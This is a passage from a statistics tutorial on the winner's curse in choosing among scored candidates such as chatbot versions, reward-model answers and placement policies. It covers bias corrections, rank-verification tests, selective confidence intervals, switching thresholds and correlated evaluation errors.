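|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | All methods equal |
| 0.2 or 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Choose by uncorrected score |
| 0.8 | Uncorrected score | Uncorrected score | Choose by uncorrected score |

The recommendation to cross-fit at a lead of 0.5 suits small experiments. With 20 people, by the formulas above, the uncorrected score is 0.10 too high and the cross-fitted forecast is only 0.04 too low. With 100 people, as calculated earlier, the uncorrected score is closer to the true value. The better choice therefore depends on the lead relative to the standard error, not on the lead alone.

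A method with little bias can still be inaccurate if its estimates vary a lot. When Berman and colleagues ranked the methods by mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance, cross-fitting lost its advantage when the options were tied. For ties, they recommend the bootstrap in their text but shrinkage in their summary table. When the best option led by a wide margin, the uncorrected score often had the smallest squared error, because there was almost no bias to correct and any correction adds noise.

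The m-out-of-n bootstrap overcorrected badly when m was small. In one setting, which drew 7 of 100 people, the forecasts near ties fell well below the true values. The choice of m may not be the only cause, because the steps Berman and colleagues list do not scale the average difference down by √(m/n). Without that factor, the correction at a tie is about 3.7 times the actual overstatement.

The rankings for bias and squared error hardly changed with yes-or-no outcomes, and the general patterns also held with three and four treatments. For a more realistic test, Berman and colleagues matched the simulation to experiments on Optimizely, a platform companies use to compare versions of their websites. They simulated 5,700 visitors divided equally among two to ten versions, with a base conversion rate of 63.3%. Each version had an 82% chance of making no difference. The best version led the second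 best by only 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations on average, so nearly all of these experiments were close to ties.

Cross-fitting again had the least bias when there were few versions, but shrinkage and the bootstrap matched it as versions were added. Shrinkage had the smallest squared error with few versions, and the bootstrap had the smallest with many. Choosing by the uncorrected score gave the lowest regret for every number of versions.

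### What to resample when a model supplies the scores

All these procedures assume that each candidate has its own measurements. A reward model's score is instead based on comparisons of other answers, usually to other prompts. Each way of repeating the scoring removes a different part of the error.

The easiest way to get a second score is to score the same answer again. This doesn't help with a typical reward model, which returns the same number each time. But some scorers are random, such as a language model that writes out a verdict and may word it differently each time. Using one verdict to choose the answer and another to report its score removes the overestimation caused by this randomness. It does not correct mistakes the model learned in training that appear in every verdict.

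An analyst can also split the training comparisons in half, train a reward model on each half, use the first model to choose among the N answers, and take the second model's score for the chosen answer as the forecast. For a bootstrap correction, the analyst resamples the comparisons, trains a new model on each resample and repeats the choice with it. The difference in step 3 is then replaced by the new winner's score under the new model minus the same answer's score under the original model. If a few people made most of the comparisons, the analyst should resample people, keeping each person's comparisons together, because one person's judgments tend to err in the same direction. Two hundred resamples require two hundred training runs, so this bootstrap is rarely practical for large models.

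Retraining on resampled data reveals the error that comes from having finitely many comparisons, because chance patterns differ between resamples, but it can't reveal an error that every retrained model makes. Suppose two answers are equally good, but every model scores the long one 1 too high because people tend to approve long answers. The first model picks the long answer, and the second, trained on separate data, gives it the same inflated score. Splitting therefore estimates the overstatement as zero when it is actually 1. Detecting this error requires new judgments of the chosen answers that don't reward length. Ensembles have the same problem when all their members share an error.

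### Judging a policy with the kind of model that chose it

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examine this problem for policies that assign each person an option, such as a treatment, a price or a place to live. Analysts train a model to predict each person's outcome under each option, assign each person the option with the best predicted outcome, and then use predictions to estimate how much the policy would improve outcomes.

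Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science*, had a language model screen 875 titles and abstracts, and read 111 papers in full. Of the 55 that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement, 53 relied on predicted outcomes to measure that improvement. In 35 of these, the same model both chose the policy and evaluated it. The most common defence, given in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately. In 19 papers, the defence was that the results were stable. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data.

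Even a separate model isn't enough. Let V(x, i) be the true average outcome of option i for person x, Q(x, i) the evaluation model's prediction, and w(x) the option that the policy picks. The forecast is too high by the average over people of

Q(x, w(x)) − V(x, w(x)).

If the policy comes from separate data and the evaluation model is right on average for every person and option, the error in the policy's estimated value averages zero, as in ordinary sample splitting. If the evaluation model is systematically wrong for some people and options, a model of the same kind trained on other data is likely to be wrong in the same places, and the policy then favours options that both models overrate.

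Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which the model is too simple. The true benefit of a dose rises in a straight line from 0 at dose 0 to 1 at dose 0.99, then drops to 0 at dose 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data, with all doses equally common. The line has a slope of 0.995 and a mean squared error of only 0.003. Its predicted benefit is highest at dose 1, at 0.995, but the actual benefit there is 0. Retraining on other data gives the same line.

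In another example, the model could represent the truth, but training biases it. Almost all past refugees went to city B, and the rest went to city A. Each refugee has a characteristic x, which is standard normal, and the outcome is b·x in both cities, with b positive. Because so few went to A, the data barely show whether x matters in both cities or only in B. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, divides the effect equally between these two explanations, so it predicts b·x in B but only b·x/2 in A. A therefore looks better for refugees with negative x. The predicted average gain from sending them there, rather than sending everyone to B, is 0.2b, but the true gain is zero. The penalty divides the effect in the same way on every large sample, so independent data and bootstrap resamples reproduce the false gain.

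Bastani and colleagues also ran a simulation more realistic than these extreme cases. Earlier studies had proposed assigning refugees to cities where a model predicted they would find work, and estimated that this would raise employment by 22% to 75%. The simulation copied the characteristics of refugees in the United States and their distribution over 43 locations. The chance of employment depended on the person and on the location, but each location changed everyone's chance by the same amount. Since every location was also filled to capacity, no reassignment could change the expected employment rate.

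Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, optimized the placement of 1,000 others and repeated this 250 times. With boosted decision trees, the method used in one of the original studies, the predicted gain was around 60%. A penalized regression and a random forest designed to reduce bias gave smaller false gains, though the ranking of the three methods changed in other versions of the simulation.

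They then kept the placement fixed and evaluated it with 250 models retrained on bootstrap resamples. For the penalized regression, the retrained models predicted even larger gains than the original. For the boosted trees, the false gain shrank but remained large. For the random forest, it almost disappeared, but in other versions of the simulation the same procedure left sizable errors in both directions. Agreement among the retrained models is therefore weak evidence that the gain is real.

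Inverse probability weighting uses only the people who received the option that the new policy would give them, and needs no predictions. It weights each person's outcome by the inverse of the probability of that assignment. If a refugee had a 5% chance of going to the recommended location and went there, the outcome counts twenty times. The estimate is unbiased if the analyst knows the probabilities, none of them is zero, and the policy comes from separate data. But it is very noisy. If 43 locations were equally common, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have gone where the policy would send them. In the simulation, the estimates were right on average but varied too widely to be useful.

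An augmented version uses predictions to reduce the noise. It starts with each person's predicted outcome under the new policy. If the person's actual assignment matches the policy's, it adds the prediction error (actual minus predicted outcome) divided by the probability of that assignment. Under the same conditions, the estimate remains unbiased even if the predictions are bad, because the added terms correct them on average, though bad predictions make it noisier.

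As Bastani and colleagues point out, the simulation doesn't show that real refugee matching fails. They sent their criticism to the original researchers before publishing it, and one team responded with new estimates. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated matching in the United States with inverse probability weighting and several augmented versions of it. The estimated gains were similar in size under all the methods and statistically significant in most cases. These estimates are much better evidence than the predicted gains, because a model's prediction errors can't bias them as long as the assignment probabilities are right. If those probabilities have to be estimated from past placements, the result still depends on the records containing everything that influenced both where refugees went and whether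 they found work.

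## Deciding whether the top option is really better

Deciding what to do with the top-scoring option takes more than correcting its score. A company that has tested sixteen new versions of a chatbot may want to know which is best, how good the top-scoring one is, and whether it beats the current version by enough to justify switching. If two new versions are both far better than the current one but indistinguishable from each other, the company should switch without knowing which is best. One version may clearly beat the other fifteen and still be worse than the current one. If the same unusually generous users rated every version, the scores can all be too high even when the differences between versions are estimated precisely.

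### Testing the winner against the runner-up

Suppose sixteen versions are scored with independent, normal errors, and each score has a standard error of 0.21. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of 0.3. If the top version scores 1.0 and the runner-up 0.4, the lead of 0.6 is 2.0 standard errors.

Gutmann and Maymin (1987), in *Is the Selected Population the Best?*, proved that if all scores are equally noisy, an analyst can compare the winner with the runner-up alone, using an ordinary two-sided 5% test. That test requires a lead of 1.96 standard errors however many candidates there are, and the winner passes with a p-value of 0.046. A cautious analyst might instead compare the winner with each of the other fifteen and apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. This correction is unnecessary, and the winner would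 fail a one-sided 5% test that used it, because the required lead rises to 2.71 standard errors.

To claim that the winner is the best, the analyst needs a significant lead over each of its fifteen rivals. If the claim is false, the analyst has wrongly found a significant lead over a rival that is truly at least as good as the winner. The other fourteen comparisons don't add to the chance of this mistake, because the analyst makes the claim only if all fifteen leads are significant. Bonferroni's correction is meant for claims that need only one significant result.

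Selection matters in one respect, because either of two tied candidates could come out ahead. A one-sided 5% test on the higher scorer would therefore give a false positive 10% of the time. A two-sided 5% test reduces this to 5%, since each candidate has a 2.5% chance of leading by at least 1.96 standard errors.

Gutmann and Maymin proved that false claims are most likely when two candidates are equally good and all the others are infinitely far behind. Adding more equally good candidates makes false claims rarer, because the top scorer must then beat all of them by the required margin. With the two-sided test, the chance of a false claim is 5% for two equally good candidates, 1.4% for three and 0.04% for sixteen.

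Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, extended the result to other kinds of data, including poll shares, success counts in clinical trials and round-robin tournaments. They applied it to a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans published on February 1, 2016, in which Donald Trump had 276 votes, Ted Cruz 214 and Marco Rubio 151. If Trump and Cruz were tied, each of their 490 combined votes would be equally likely to go to either man. A split at least as uneven as 276 to 214 would then have a probability of 0.006, so Trump's lead passes the test despite the ten or so other names in the poll. Repeating the test on each neighbouring pair down the list, until one fails, confirms the first four places. Cruz won the caucuses held that day. The test accounts only for random sampling error, not for late changes of mind or a sample that differs from the people who turn out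 to vote.

The same method gives a lower limit for the winner's lead, which in the chatbot example is 0.6 − 1.96 × 0.3 = 0.012. The company can be fairly confident that the top version is the best of the sixteen, but not that its lead is large enough to matter.

The required lead is slightly smaller if the analyst claims only that no rival is better, because a tie then doesn't count as a mistake. Hung and Fithian show that the permitted error rate can then rise by a factor of N/(N − 1), which lowers the threshold for sixteen candidates to 1.93. For two candidates the factor is 2, so the two-sided test becomes one-sided, as *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) also points out.

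### Unequal noise and the choice of rival

If some scores are noisier than others, the runner-up may not be the option most likely to be better than the winner. Suppose the winner scores 2.0 and the runner-up 1.4, each with a standard error of 0.2, while a third candidate scores 1.2 with a standard error of 0.6. The winner leads the runner-up by 2.1 standard errors of their difference but leads the third candidate by only 1.3, so the third could easily be the best. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (2025) gives a valid test for this case.

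Sood (2025), in *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure*, covers correlated errors as well, such as those of models scored on the same test questions. The rule is to divide the winner's lead over each rival by the standard error of that difference, take the smallest result, and apply the two-sided test to it. Sood proves that this keeps the rate of false claims at or below 5% for normal errors with a known covariance. (Correlation between candidates' errors changes the standard errors of the differences, sometimes greatly.)

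Sood compares the rule with Tukey's test, a standard method that protects all pairwise comparisons at once. Tukey's threshold rises with the number of candidates and is about 3.4 standard errors for sixteen independent, equally noisy ones. An analyst needs that protection to report every difference among the sixteen, but not to name only the best.

### How often the bootstrap puts a candidate first

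Analysts also report how often each candidate comes first across bootstrap resamples, to judge whether the winner is truly the best. A candidate that comes first in 97% of resamples does not necessarily have a 97% chance of being truly the best.

With two candidates and normal errors, the leader's frequency is close to Φ(g/τ), where g is the observed lead and τ its standard error. If the two are truly tied, g/τ is distributed as the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so the leader's frequency is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%. It averages 75% and exceeds 95% in one experiment out of ten. As with the bootstrap correction of the winner's score, more data don't help near ties. Matching the two-sided 5% test would require a frequency of at least 97.5%.

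The bootstrap frequency equals the posterior probability that the leader is better if the prior is so vague that scores need no shrinkage. With the normal prior used earlier, the true difference has a posterior mean of h · g and a standard deviation of √h · τ, so this probability is Φ(√h · g/τ). For a lead of two standard errors and h = 1/2, the probability is 92%, while the bootstrap frequency is 97.7%.

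With more than two candidates, the frequency also depends on how many score close to the top one. In the chatbot example, it is 97.7% if the other fourteen versions are far behind, but only 83% if they all match the runner-up's score of 0.4. The test's p-value is 0.046 in both cases. A frequency threshold that suits two candidates is therefore too strict when many candidates have close scores.

### Intervals for the winner's true value

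An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score. If sixteen candidates all have the same true value, the winner's interval contains that value only 67% of the time. With two such candidates, it still contains the true value 95% of the time, but when it misses, the whole interval is almost always too high.

The simplest fix is to widen every candidate's confidence interval until all the intervals are likely to contain their true values at once. The winner's interval then contains its true value with at least that probability, whichever candidate wins. With Bonferroni's correction, sixteen intervals must each extend 2.96 standard errors in both directions for 95% joint confidence. This works for any dependence between the errors, but the width is the same whether the winner is barely or far ahead.

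Conditional inference uses the fact that the candidate won. If errors are independent and R is the runner-up's score, the winner's score S must have been above R, or another candidate would have won. For a supposed true value V, the chance that a winning score is at least as high as the one observed is

[1 − Φ((S − V)/e)] / [1 − Φ((R − V)/e)].

The 95% conditional interval contains every V for which this chance lies between 2.5% and 97.5%. If the winner is far ahead, the denominator is nearly 1 and the interval is almost the same as the ordinary one. Near a tie, the interval extends very far down, because a very poor candidate that wins by luck usually wins by a tiny margin, so a tiny lead is compatible with a very low true value. Kivaranovic and Leeb proved that such intervals have infinite length on average.

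Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed a hybrid method to limit this. It first calculates very cautious simultaneous intervals, typically using a tenth of the permitted error rate. It then repeats the conditional calculation with the rest of the error rate, also assuming that the winner's true value lies inside its cautious interval. The final interval can never extend beyond the cautious one.

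Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose another method, the zoom correction, which concentrates on the candidates that could plausibly be best:

1. For each possible list of true values, draw a box around it. Every candidate gets an interval of radius r, except that a candidate trailing the best by D gets a radius of D/2 if that is larger.
2. Make r as small as possible while the scores would still fall inside the box with a probability of at least 95%.
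3. Keep every list whose box contains the observed scores. The winner's interval runs from the lowest to the highest value that these lists give it.

Candidates far behind have such wide intervals in the box that their scores hardly ever fall outside, so they account for almost none of the 5% error probability. If all the other candidates are far enough behind, r shrinks to the ordinary 1.96 standard errors. The analyst also doesn't need to know how the errors depend on one another, because the candidates' separate error probabilities can be added up.

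The table shows how far each 95% interval extends below the winner's score, in standard errors of that score. The figures are for sixteen candidates with independent, equally noisy scores, none far behind the winner. The zoom correction is the version that allows any dependence between scores.

| Winner's lead, in standard errors of the difference | Conditional | Hybrid | Zoom correction |
|---|---|---|---|
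| 0.1 | 26.1 | 3.60 | 2.96 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 3.53 | 2.96 |
| 1 | 2.97 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 2.07 | 2.11 | 2.96 |

This version of the zoom correction gives the same lower limit as Bonferroni unless some candidate trails the winner by more than 11.8 standard errors, which is four times the Bonferroni radius in this example. If all fifteen rivals trail by 15 standard errors, the distance from the winner's score down to the lower limit falls to 1.96 standard errors. The hybrid method's distance levels off at 2.00 because it uses part of the error rate for the cautious intervals.

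In simulations with 10 to 1,000 candidates, Zrnic and Fithian found that conditional intervals were often very wide and highly variable. Hybrid intervals were about as wide as those from their own method, but wider when there were many candidates. On twenty years of temperature records, the conditional intervals were very wide for the warmest and coldest days of the year, which have close competitors, but were the shortest for the warmest and coldest of about 2,000 locations. Zrnic and Fithian consider the hybrid method usually the most precise when errors are normal with a known covariance, and suggest combining it with theirs.

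The conditional and hybrid methods are hard to use on model leaderboards, where the scores depend on one another in complicated ways, so Zrnic and Fithian compared the zoom correction with Bonferroni's for this case. Besides an interval, both methods give a set of candidates that contains the truly best one with a chosen probability, here 90%. They used data from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two unnamed language models.

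| Measure | Candidates left by the zoom correction | Candidates left by Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, share of comparisons won | 6 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, Bradley–Terry score | 1 | 2 |
| ImageNet, right label ranked first | 3 | 3 |
| ImageNet, right label among the top five | 3 | 4 |

The sets are larger than you might expect from the winner-against-runner-up test. In the chatbot example, the 95% set contains every version within 1.25 points (2 × 2.96 standard errors) of the top score, so it still includes the runner-up, even though the winner passed the test against it. The set is less precise because it comes from a guarantee about all sixteen true values at once. The advantage is that the zoom interval is valid for both the winner's true value and the best true value among the options, so the analyst doesn't have to decide beforehand which to estimate.

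Berman and colleagues found the hybrid intervals too wide in their simulations and warn that too much caution could make a manager reject a worthwhile option. Their method first checks whether the leading options look tied, and if so uses a critical value suited to ties. In their simulations, its 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage at every size of lead, though the proof applies only to large samples in which the true lead stays fixed.

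### When to replace the default

Berman and colleagues distinguish choosing the best of several new options from deciding whether a challenger should replace a well-tested default. Most challengers to an optimized default probably make no difference. Correcting the winner's score can make it harder to decide whether to replace the default, because the correction adds noise. A manager may then no longer be able to say confidently that the challenger is better.

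If the decision maker simply wants the highest average true value, no significance test is needed. Let D be the measured gain over the default, with an error of standard deviation e. Suppose that the true gains of proposed changes are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s. By the shrinkage formula, the expected true gain is

μ + h(D − μ), with h = s² / (s² + e²).

This is positive when hD > −(1 − h)μ. Dividing by h, and using (1 − h)/h = e²/s², gives the rule to switch when

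D > −μ · e²/s².

If switching itself loses k, in the same units as the gain, the expected gain has to exceed k, and the threshold for the measured gain becomes k + (k − μ) · e²/s². Because the expected gain is a posterior mean, this threshold doesn't depend on the number of candidates, as long as the errors of the measured gains are independent.

Hu and Tang apply the rule to their instruction-rewriting models. Keeping every rewrite that scores better than the current version sets the threshold at zero, which is right only if μ = 0. When most rewrites do harm, many bad ones pass this threshold. For example, a rewrite that is truly worse by one standard error scores higher than the current version 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average.

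A significance test doesn't solve this, because its threshold depends on e but not on μ or s. In the table, the average change lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points and s is also 2 points.

| Standard error of the measured gain | Switching threshold | Threshold of a one-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 18 | 9.9 |

The test rejects changes that are probably improvements when measurements are precise and accepts changes that are probably harmful when measurements are noisy. If the average change instead raised accuracy by 2 points, the thresholds in the second column would become −0.5, −4.5 and −18, and the decision maker should often switch even when measured accuracy falls.

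Both situations can arise at different stages of one project, so a single threshold would be wrong at one of them. When Hu and Tang started from a one-sentence instruction for classifying questions, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites were improvements. After the first round, across their tasks and models, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, and the average effect was a loss of 0.2 to 13.5 points.

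The default's own score is often noisy as well, and any error in it affects the measured gains of all K candidates. Hu and Tang's full formula for the expected true gain separates a candidate's lead over the other candidates, which is free of this error, from the average gain D̄:

μ + [s²/(s² + a²)] · (D − D̄) + [s²/(s² + a² + K · c²)] · (D̄ − μ).

Here a is the standard deviation of each candidate's own error, and c is the standard deviation of the error shared by all the gains. Suppose there are four candidates, with s = a = c = 1 and μ = −1. If the measured gains are 3, 0, 0 and −1, the best candidate's expected true gain is 0.50, so switching is right. If they are 3, 2.5, 2.5 and 2, its expected true gain is −0.17, so keeping the default is better. When every candidate seems much better than the default, the most likely explanation is that the default's score was too low. The simple threshold,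 with e² = a² + c² = 2, is 2 in both cases. The top measured gain of 3 exceeds it, so applying that threshold would mean switching both times.

The rule maximizes the expected gain from one decision and doesn't account for how that decision affects later ones. It requires reasonable estimates of μ and s, for instance from earlier changes measured on a large test set.

### Policies designed to pass a later test

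Sometimes a decision maker has to convince others, and can switch only if a test on new data shows a significant improvement. This requirement matters most for policies that assign each person an option. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) evaluates such policies by inverse probability weighting on held-out data. If a policy always recommends the option with the highest predicted outcome, the estimate is very noisy, because few people in the data happened to receive the option it recommends for them. Even a policy that is truly better may therefore fail the test.

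They consider two goals, the expected gain and the expected z-score, which is the gain divided by its standard error. Their method starts from each person's probability of receiving each option in the data. With one treatment and a control group, it shifts each person's probability of treatment toward the option predicted to be better for them. The shift is proportional to the predicted effect divided by the variance that this person adds to the estimate.

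At first the expected gain and its standard error grow in proportion, so the z-score stays the same. Once someone's probability reaches 0 or 1 and can't move any further, each increase in the expected gain lowers the z-score. The best compromises between gain and z-score range from that point to the policy that gives everyone the option with the best predicted outcome. All of them except that policy assign at least some people at random.

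In a small example, two people each have an average outcome of 1 with treatment and −1 without it, and each had a 50% chance of treatment in the data. The first person's outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and the second's 0.1. Always treating both people raises the average outcome by 1, with an expected z-score of 2.0. The policy with the highest z-score always treats the second person but raises the first person's chance of treatment only from 50% to 50.5%. Its z-score is 10.0, but it raises the average outcome by only about half as much.

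Bastani and colleagues tested the method on an experiment in which a pharmacy chain sent about 680,000 patients one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. A model trained on part of the data predicted that sending each patient the most promising message would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On the rest of the data, the estimated increase was only 3.5% and not statistically significant. A compromise policy, which gave 47% of patients a fixed message and chose at random for the others, had about the same estimated increase, and this increase was significant at the 95% level. A more cautious policy had about half the estimated increase, significant at the 99% level. The model's predictions were far too high for these policies too, so the method makes a gain easier to confirm but does not correct the model's overestimates.

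Bastani and colleagues warn against trying many compromises on the test data, because that would reintroduce the selection problem, and they give a formula for choosing one in advance. But they define the two vaccination policies by the significance levels each reached on the test data. If they picked the policies after seeing those results, the stated confidence is somewhat too high.

In simulated refugee placements where no policy could raise employment, no compromise policy showed a statistically significant gain. In simulations where location had a small effect that differed between people, the policy with the highest predicted outcome failed the significance test, but some compromise policies with similar gains passed at the 99% level.

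### Choosing when no candidate stands out

Often no candidate passes any of these tests. In the normal model with sixteen candidates and s = e = 1, the winner's lead over the runner-up is significant less than 1% of the time, but the winner is still worth 1.25 more on average than a candidate picked at random, as calculated earlier. Someone who has to choose one of the sixteen should therefore take the one with the top score anyway, or the one with the highest posterior mean if some scores are noisier than others. After a failed test, they just shouldn't claim to have found the best candidate.

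If the choice can wait, measuring the top options again is most useful when their scores are close. In the same model, the decision maker could measure the top two once more with the same precision and then pick whichever looks better on all the evidence.

| Lead of the winner's score over the runner-up's | Expected increase in true value from measuring both again |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.68 (the average for sixteen candidates) | 0.10 |
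| 2.77 (just enough to pass the test) | 0.002 |

The new measurements also give an unbiased estimate of the winner's value, but only if they aren't used to choose between the two leaders.

A company that can keep its default should compare the winner's measured gain with the switching threshold, which includes the cost of the change. If the gain is below the threshold, the default has the higher expected value after accounting for that cost, even when the winner is clearly the best of the new options.

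## Errors shared between candidates

Most of the formulas for overstatement, shrinkage and resampling assume that each candidate's error is independent of the others. That is rarely true when all the candidates are scored by the same model, by the same people or on the same test questions. For example, if the same unusually generous users rate every version of a chatbot, their generosity adds a common error to all the versions' scores.

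### The part that cancels and the part that doesn't

Write the score of candidate i as

S(i) = V(i) + c + u(i),

where c is the shared error, which is the same for every candidate, and u(i) is the idiosyncratic error. If a single score has error variance e² and any two candidates' errors have correlation ρ, then c has variance ρe² and u(i) has variance (1 − ρ)e².

Adding c to every score leaves their order unchanged, so the winner w is the candidate with the highest V(i) + u(i), and its score overstates its true value by c + u(w). Regret compares two true values, so the only errors that affect it are the idiosyncratic ones, which can change which candidate wins. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) makes the same distinction for reward models, where an offset common to all answers to a prompt changes the overstatement but not the regret.

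In the normal model, the earlier formulas still hold if (1 − ρ)e² replaces e² and c averages zero:

E[V(w)] = m + k(N) · s² / √(s² + (1 − ρ)e²),

E[S(w) − V(w)] = k(N) · (1 − ρ)e² / √(s² + (1 − ρ)e²).

The table uses s = e = 1, m = 0 and sixteen candidates. The noise level of each score is the same in every row, and only the correlation changes.

| Error correlation | Winner's true value | Overstatement | Regret | Standard deviation of the shared error | Chance that the winner's score is too low |
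|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.52 | 0 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 1.61 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 37% |
| 0.95 | 1.72 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 47% |

When the candidates' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average overstatement falls from 1.25 to 0.32 and the choice is much better. But the shared error still moves all sixteen scores up or down together, with a standard deviation of 0.89, so the overstatement in any one decision can be far from the average. Shared errors average out over many prompts if each prompt has its own, but not if the same people rated everything too generously.

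The choice improves only because the table holds the total noise fixed, so a larger shared part leaves less noise specific to each candidate. Adding a shared error to the existing errors would make the choice no better or worse.

Correlation between true values has the opposite effect. Suppose the errors are independent, but the true values have a correlation of 0.8 because some prompts are easier to answer well than others. The winner is then worth only 0.32 more than the average candidate, and its score overstates its value by 1.61, the reverse of the figures for correlated errors.

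### How large the shared part is

Gains measured against a common default have correlated errors even if every score is independent. If the default's score is as noisy as the candidates', it contributes half of the error variance in every gain, so the correlation is 0.5. In Hu and Tang's instruction-rewriting runs, idiosyncratic error made up about 44% to 60% of the variance, close to the half expected from independent scores. To estimate this share, they took the difference between two candidates' results on each test question, which cancels the default's results and the difficulty common to both candidates. Half the variance of these differences, divided by the number of questions, gives the idiosyncratic variance of a measured gain. The rest of the gain's variance is shared.

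Afrin and Shihab compare a reward model's errors on two answers to the same prompt, which removes the error that the prompt adds equally to both scores. This requires a trustworthy quality label for both answers.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how correlated errors are for verifiers, which are programs that check an answer against the known solution. A small language model answered each of 24,998 mathematics problems eight times. The verifier's errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. An average over N scores whose errors have correlation ρ is as noisy as an average over N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) scores with independent errors, so averaging the eight scores reduces noise only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones. The correlation ranged from about zero for answers with units or percent signs to 0.69 for answers with square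 roots.

Hard problems may produce more verifier errors, and Xin doesn't separate this from the effect of the answer's form. These errors can also affect which answer is selected, unlike a constant offset, which cancels. If a verifier rejects every right answer written as a fraction, those answers score no higher than the wrong ones, so selecting by score can't separate the two.

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) reports a small experiment on self-improving agents in which training and test results differed by 0.20. It attributes 0.09 of this gap to an effect shared by every candidate and 0.11 to picking the best one, though the confidence intervals for both parts include zero.

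### Shrinkage with correlated errors

Suppose the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1 (s = e = 1). Shrinkage that assumes independent errors then multiplies every difference between scores by 0.50. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the right multiplier is 1/1.2 = 0.83, because the shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from another, leaving only the error specific to each candidate.

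The average score S̄ needs a separate weight. The candidates' average true value has variance s²/N around m. In S̄, the idiosyncratic errors add (1 − ρ)e²/N to this variance, and the shared error adds the whole of ρe². The posterior mean is therefore

P(i) = m + h₁ · (S(i) − S̄) + h₂ · (S̄ − m),

h₁ = s² / (s² + (1 − ρ)e²),

h₂ = s² / (s² + (1 − ρ)e² + Nρe²).

Hu and Tang's rule for gains over a default has the same form. Here h₁ is 0.83 and h₂ is 0.07. If all sixteen scores rise by 1, the correct forecast rises by only 0.07, but the formula for independent errors raises it by 0.50. The winner's score averages 1.93 and its true value averages 1.61, but the formula for independent errors gives a forecast of 0.97. A company using that forecast would keep a default worth 1.2, and would usually do worse than if it had switched to the winner.

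Estimating the prior from the scores makes the mistake worse. The variance of the sixteen scores is about 1.2, because the shared error doesn't spread them out. An analyst who knows that each score has an error variance of 1 and subtracts it would estimate the variance of the true values as 0.2, when it is actually 1. The weight would fall to 0.17 and the winner's forecast to about 0.32, a fifth of its true value. The analyst should subtract only the idiosyncratic variance, 0.2. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* (2014) points out that existing empirical Bayes corrections assumed independent estimates, and that ignoring dependence can make corrected estimates inaccurate.

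The value of h₂ is small only because m is known. If candidates are known to be worth 0 on average and these sixteen score 1.5 on average, the shared error is the obvious explanation. But for a new prompt, nobody knows how good the typical answer is. If the average true value also varies between prompts, with a variance of 0.8, the weight on S̄ rises from 0.07 to 0.51, because a high average score is then about equally likely to come from good answers and from a shared error that raises every score.

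Scoring one candidate of known value makes the shared error much easier to estimate. Suppose the company adds a reference answer worth exactly 0, and the model gives it a score of 1.5. From that score alone, the best estimate of the shared error is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the standard deviation of the shared error falls from 0.89 to 0.40.

The general formula covers any pattern of correlation. It follows from a proposal by Smith and Winkler, quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, to put a single prior on the whole list of true values. If true values and errors are normal, let S and m be the lists of scores and prior means, T the covariance matrix of the true values, and R that of the errors. The list of posterior means is

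P = m + T(T + R)⁻¹(S − m).

When every candidate has the same variances and correlations, this reduces to the formula with h₁ and h₂, and the ranking stays the same. If the variances or correlations differ, the ranking can change, because one candidate's score then gives information about another's error.

### Resampling all candidates together

The difference between two scores has a standard error of e√(2(1 − ρ)). With e = 1, this is 1.41 for independent errors but 0.63 at a correlation of 0.8. In the earlier chatbot test, a lead of 0.6 was 2.0 standard errors. With the same noise in each score and a correlation of 0.8, the same lead would be 4.5 standard errors.

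An analyst who resamples each candidate's data separately loses this precision. Suppose two versions of a chatbot answer the same 100 questions. Version A gets 70 right and version B gets 60.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 58 | 12 |
| A wrong | 2 | 28 |

If the analyst draws questions separately for each version, A's lead of 10 points has a standard error of 6.7 points, and A comes first in about 93% of resamples. Paired resampling draws one set of questions and uses both versions' results on it. Only the 14 questions on which the versions differ then affect the lead, so its standard error falls to 3.6 points, and A comes first in more than 99% of resamples.

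Separate resampling also overcorrects the winner's score. In the normal model with sixteen candidates, s = e = 1 and an error correlation of 0.8, it subtracts 1.19 on average, nearly four times the actual overstatement of 0.32. Paired resampling subtracts 0.30. If only the scores and their covariances are available, the analyst can draw new scores for all candidates together from a fitted distribution. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* extends a bootstrap by Simon and Simon to dependent estimates in this way.

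Sample splitting should likewise put each question in the same half for every candidate. If different users rated the second half, the winner's score on that half contains a new error shared between candidates. This error averages zero, but it leaves the winner's true score uncertain.

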